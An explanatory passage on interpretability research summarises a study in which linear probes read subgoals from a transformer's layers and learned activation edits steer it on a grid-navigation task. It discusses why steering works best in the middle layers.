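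Evidence from a different kind of model suggests that the gap between reading and steering can depend on which layer a researcher records. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each next action of agents crossing a small grid. The agents had to visit coloured squares in a set order while avoiding walls. The model learned by imitation, without reward, from records that showed what the agents saw and did but not where they were going.

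A linear probe could read the current subgoal from the model's activations. Its predictions became more certain later in a run, when there was more behaviour to base them on. In a six-layer model, the probe worked well from about the fourth layer onward.

Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a separate edit for each subgoal. Each edit changes the activations *e* at one layer to *e* + *Ue*, where *U* is a matrix. When they applied these edits in the right order, the model completed new combinations of subgoals, in longer sequences than it had seen in training. The edits worked best near the middle of the network and less well close to the end, although the probe could still read the subgoal there.

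They suggest that the network needs several layers to turn a subgoal into a movement. This process is probably mostly complete by the last layer, so changing the subgoal there is too late to affect the action. Unlike the Sokoban experiments, this one didn't test the probe's own weights. The researchers trained the edits to produce the right actions, so their success shows where the model is easy to steer, but not whether it uses exactly what the probe detects. The researchers could compare the two directly by making edits from the probe's weights at every layer and measuring how often the model heads for the new subgoal.
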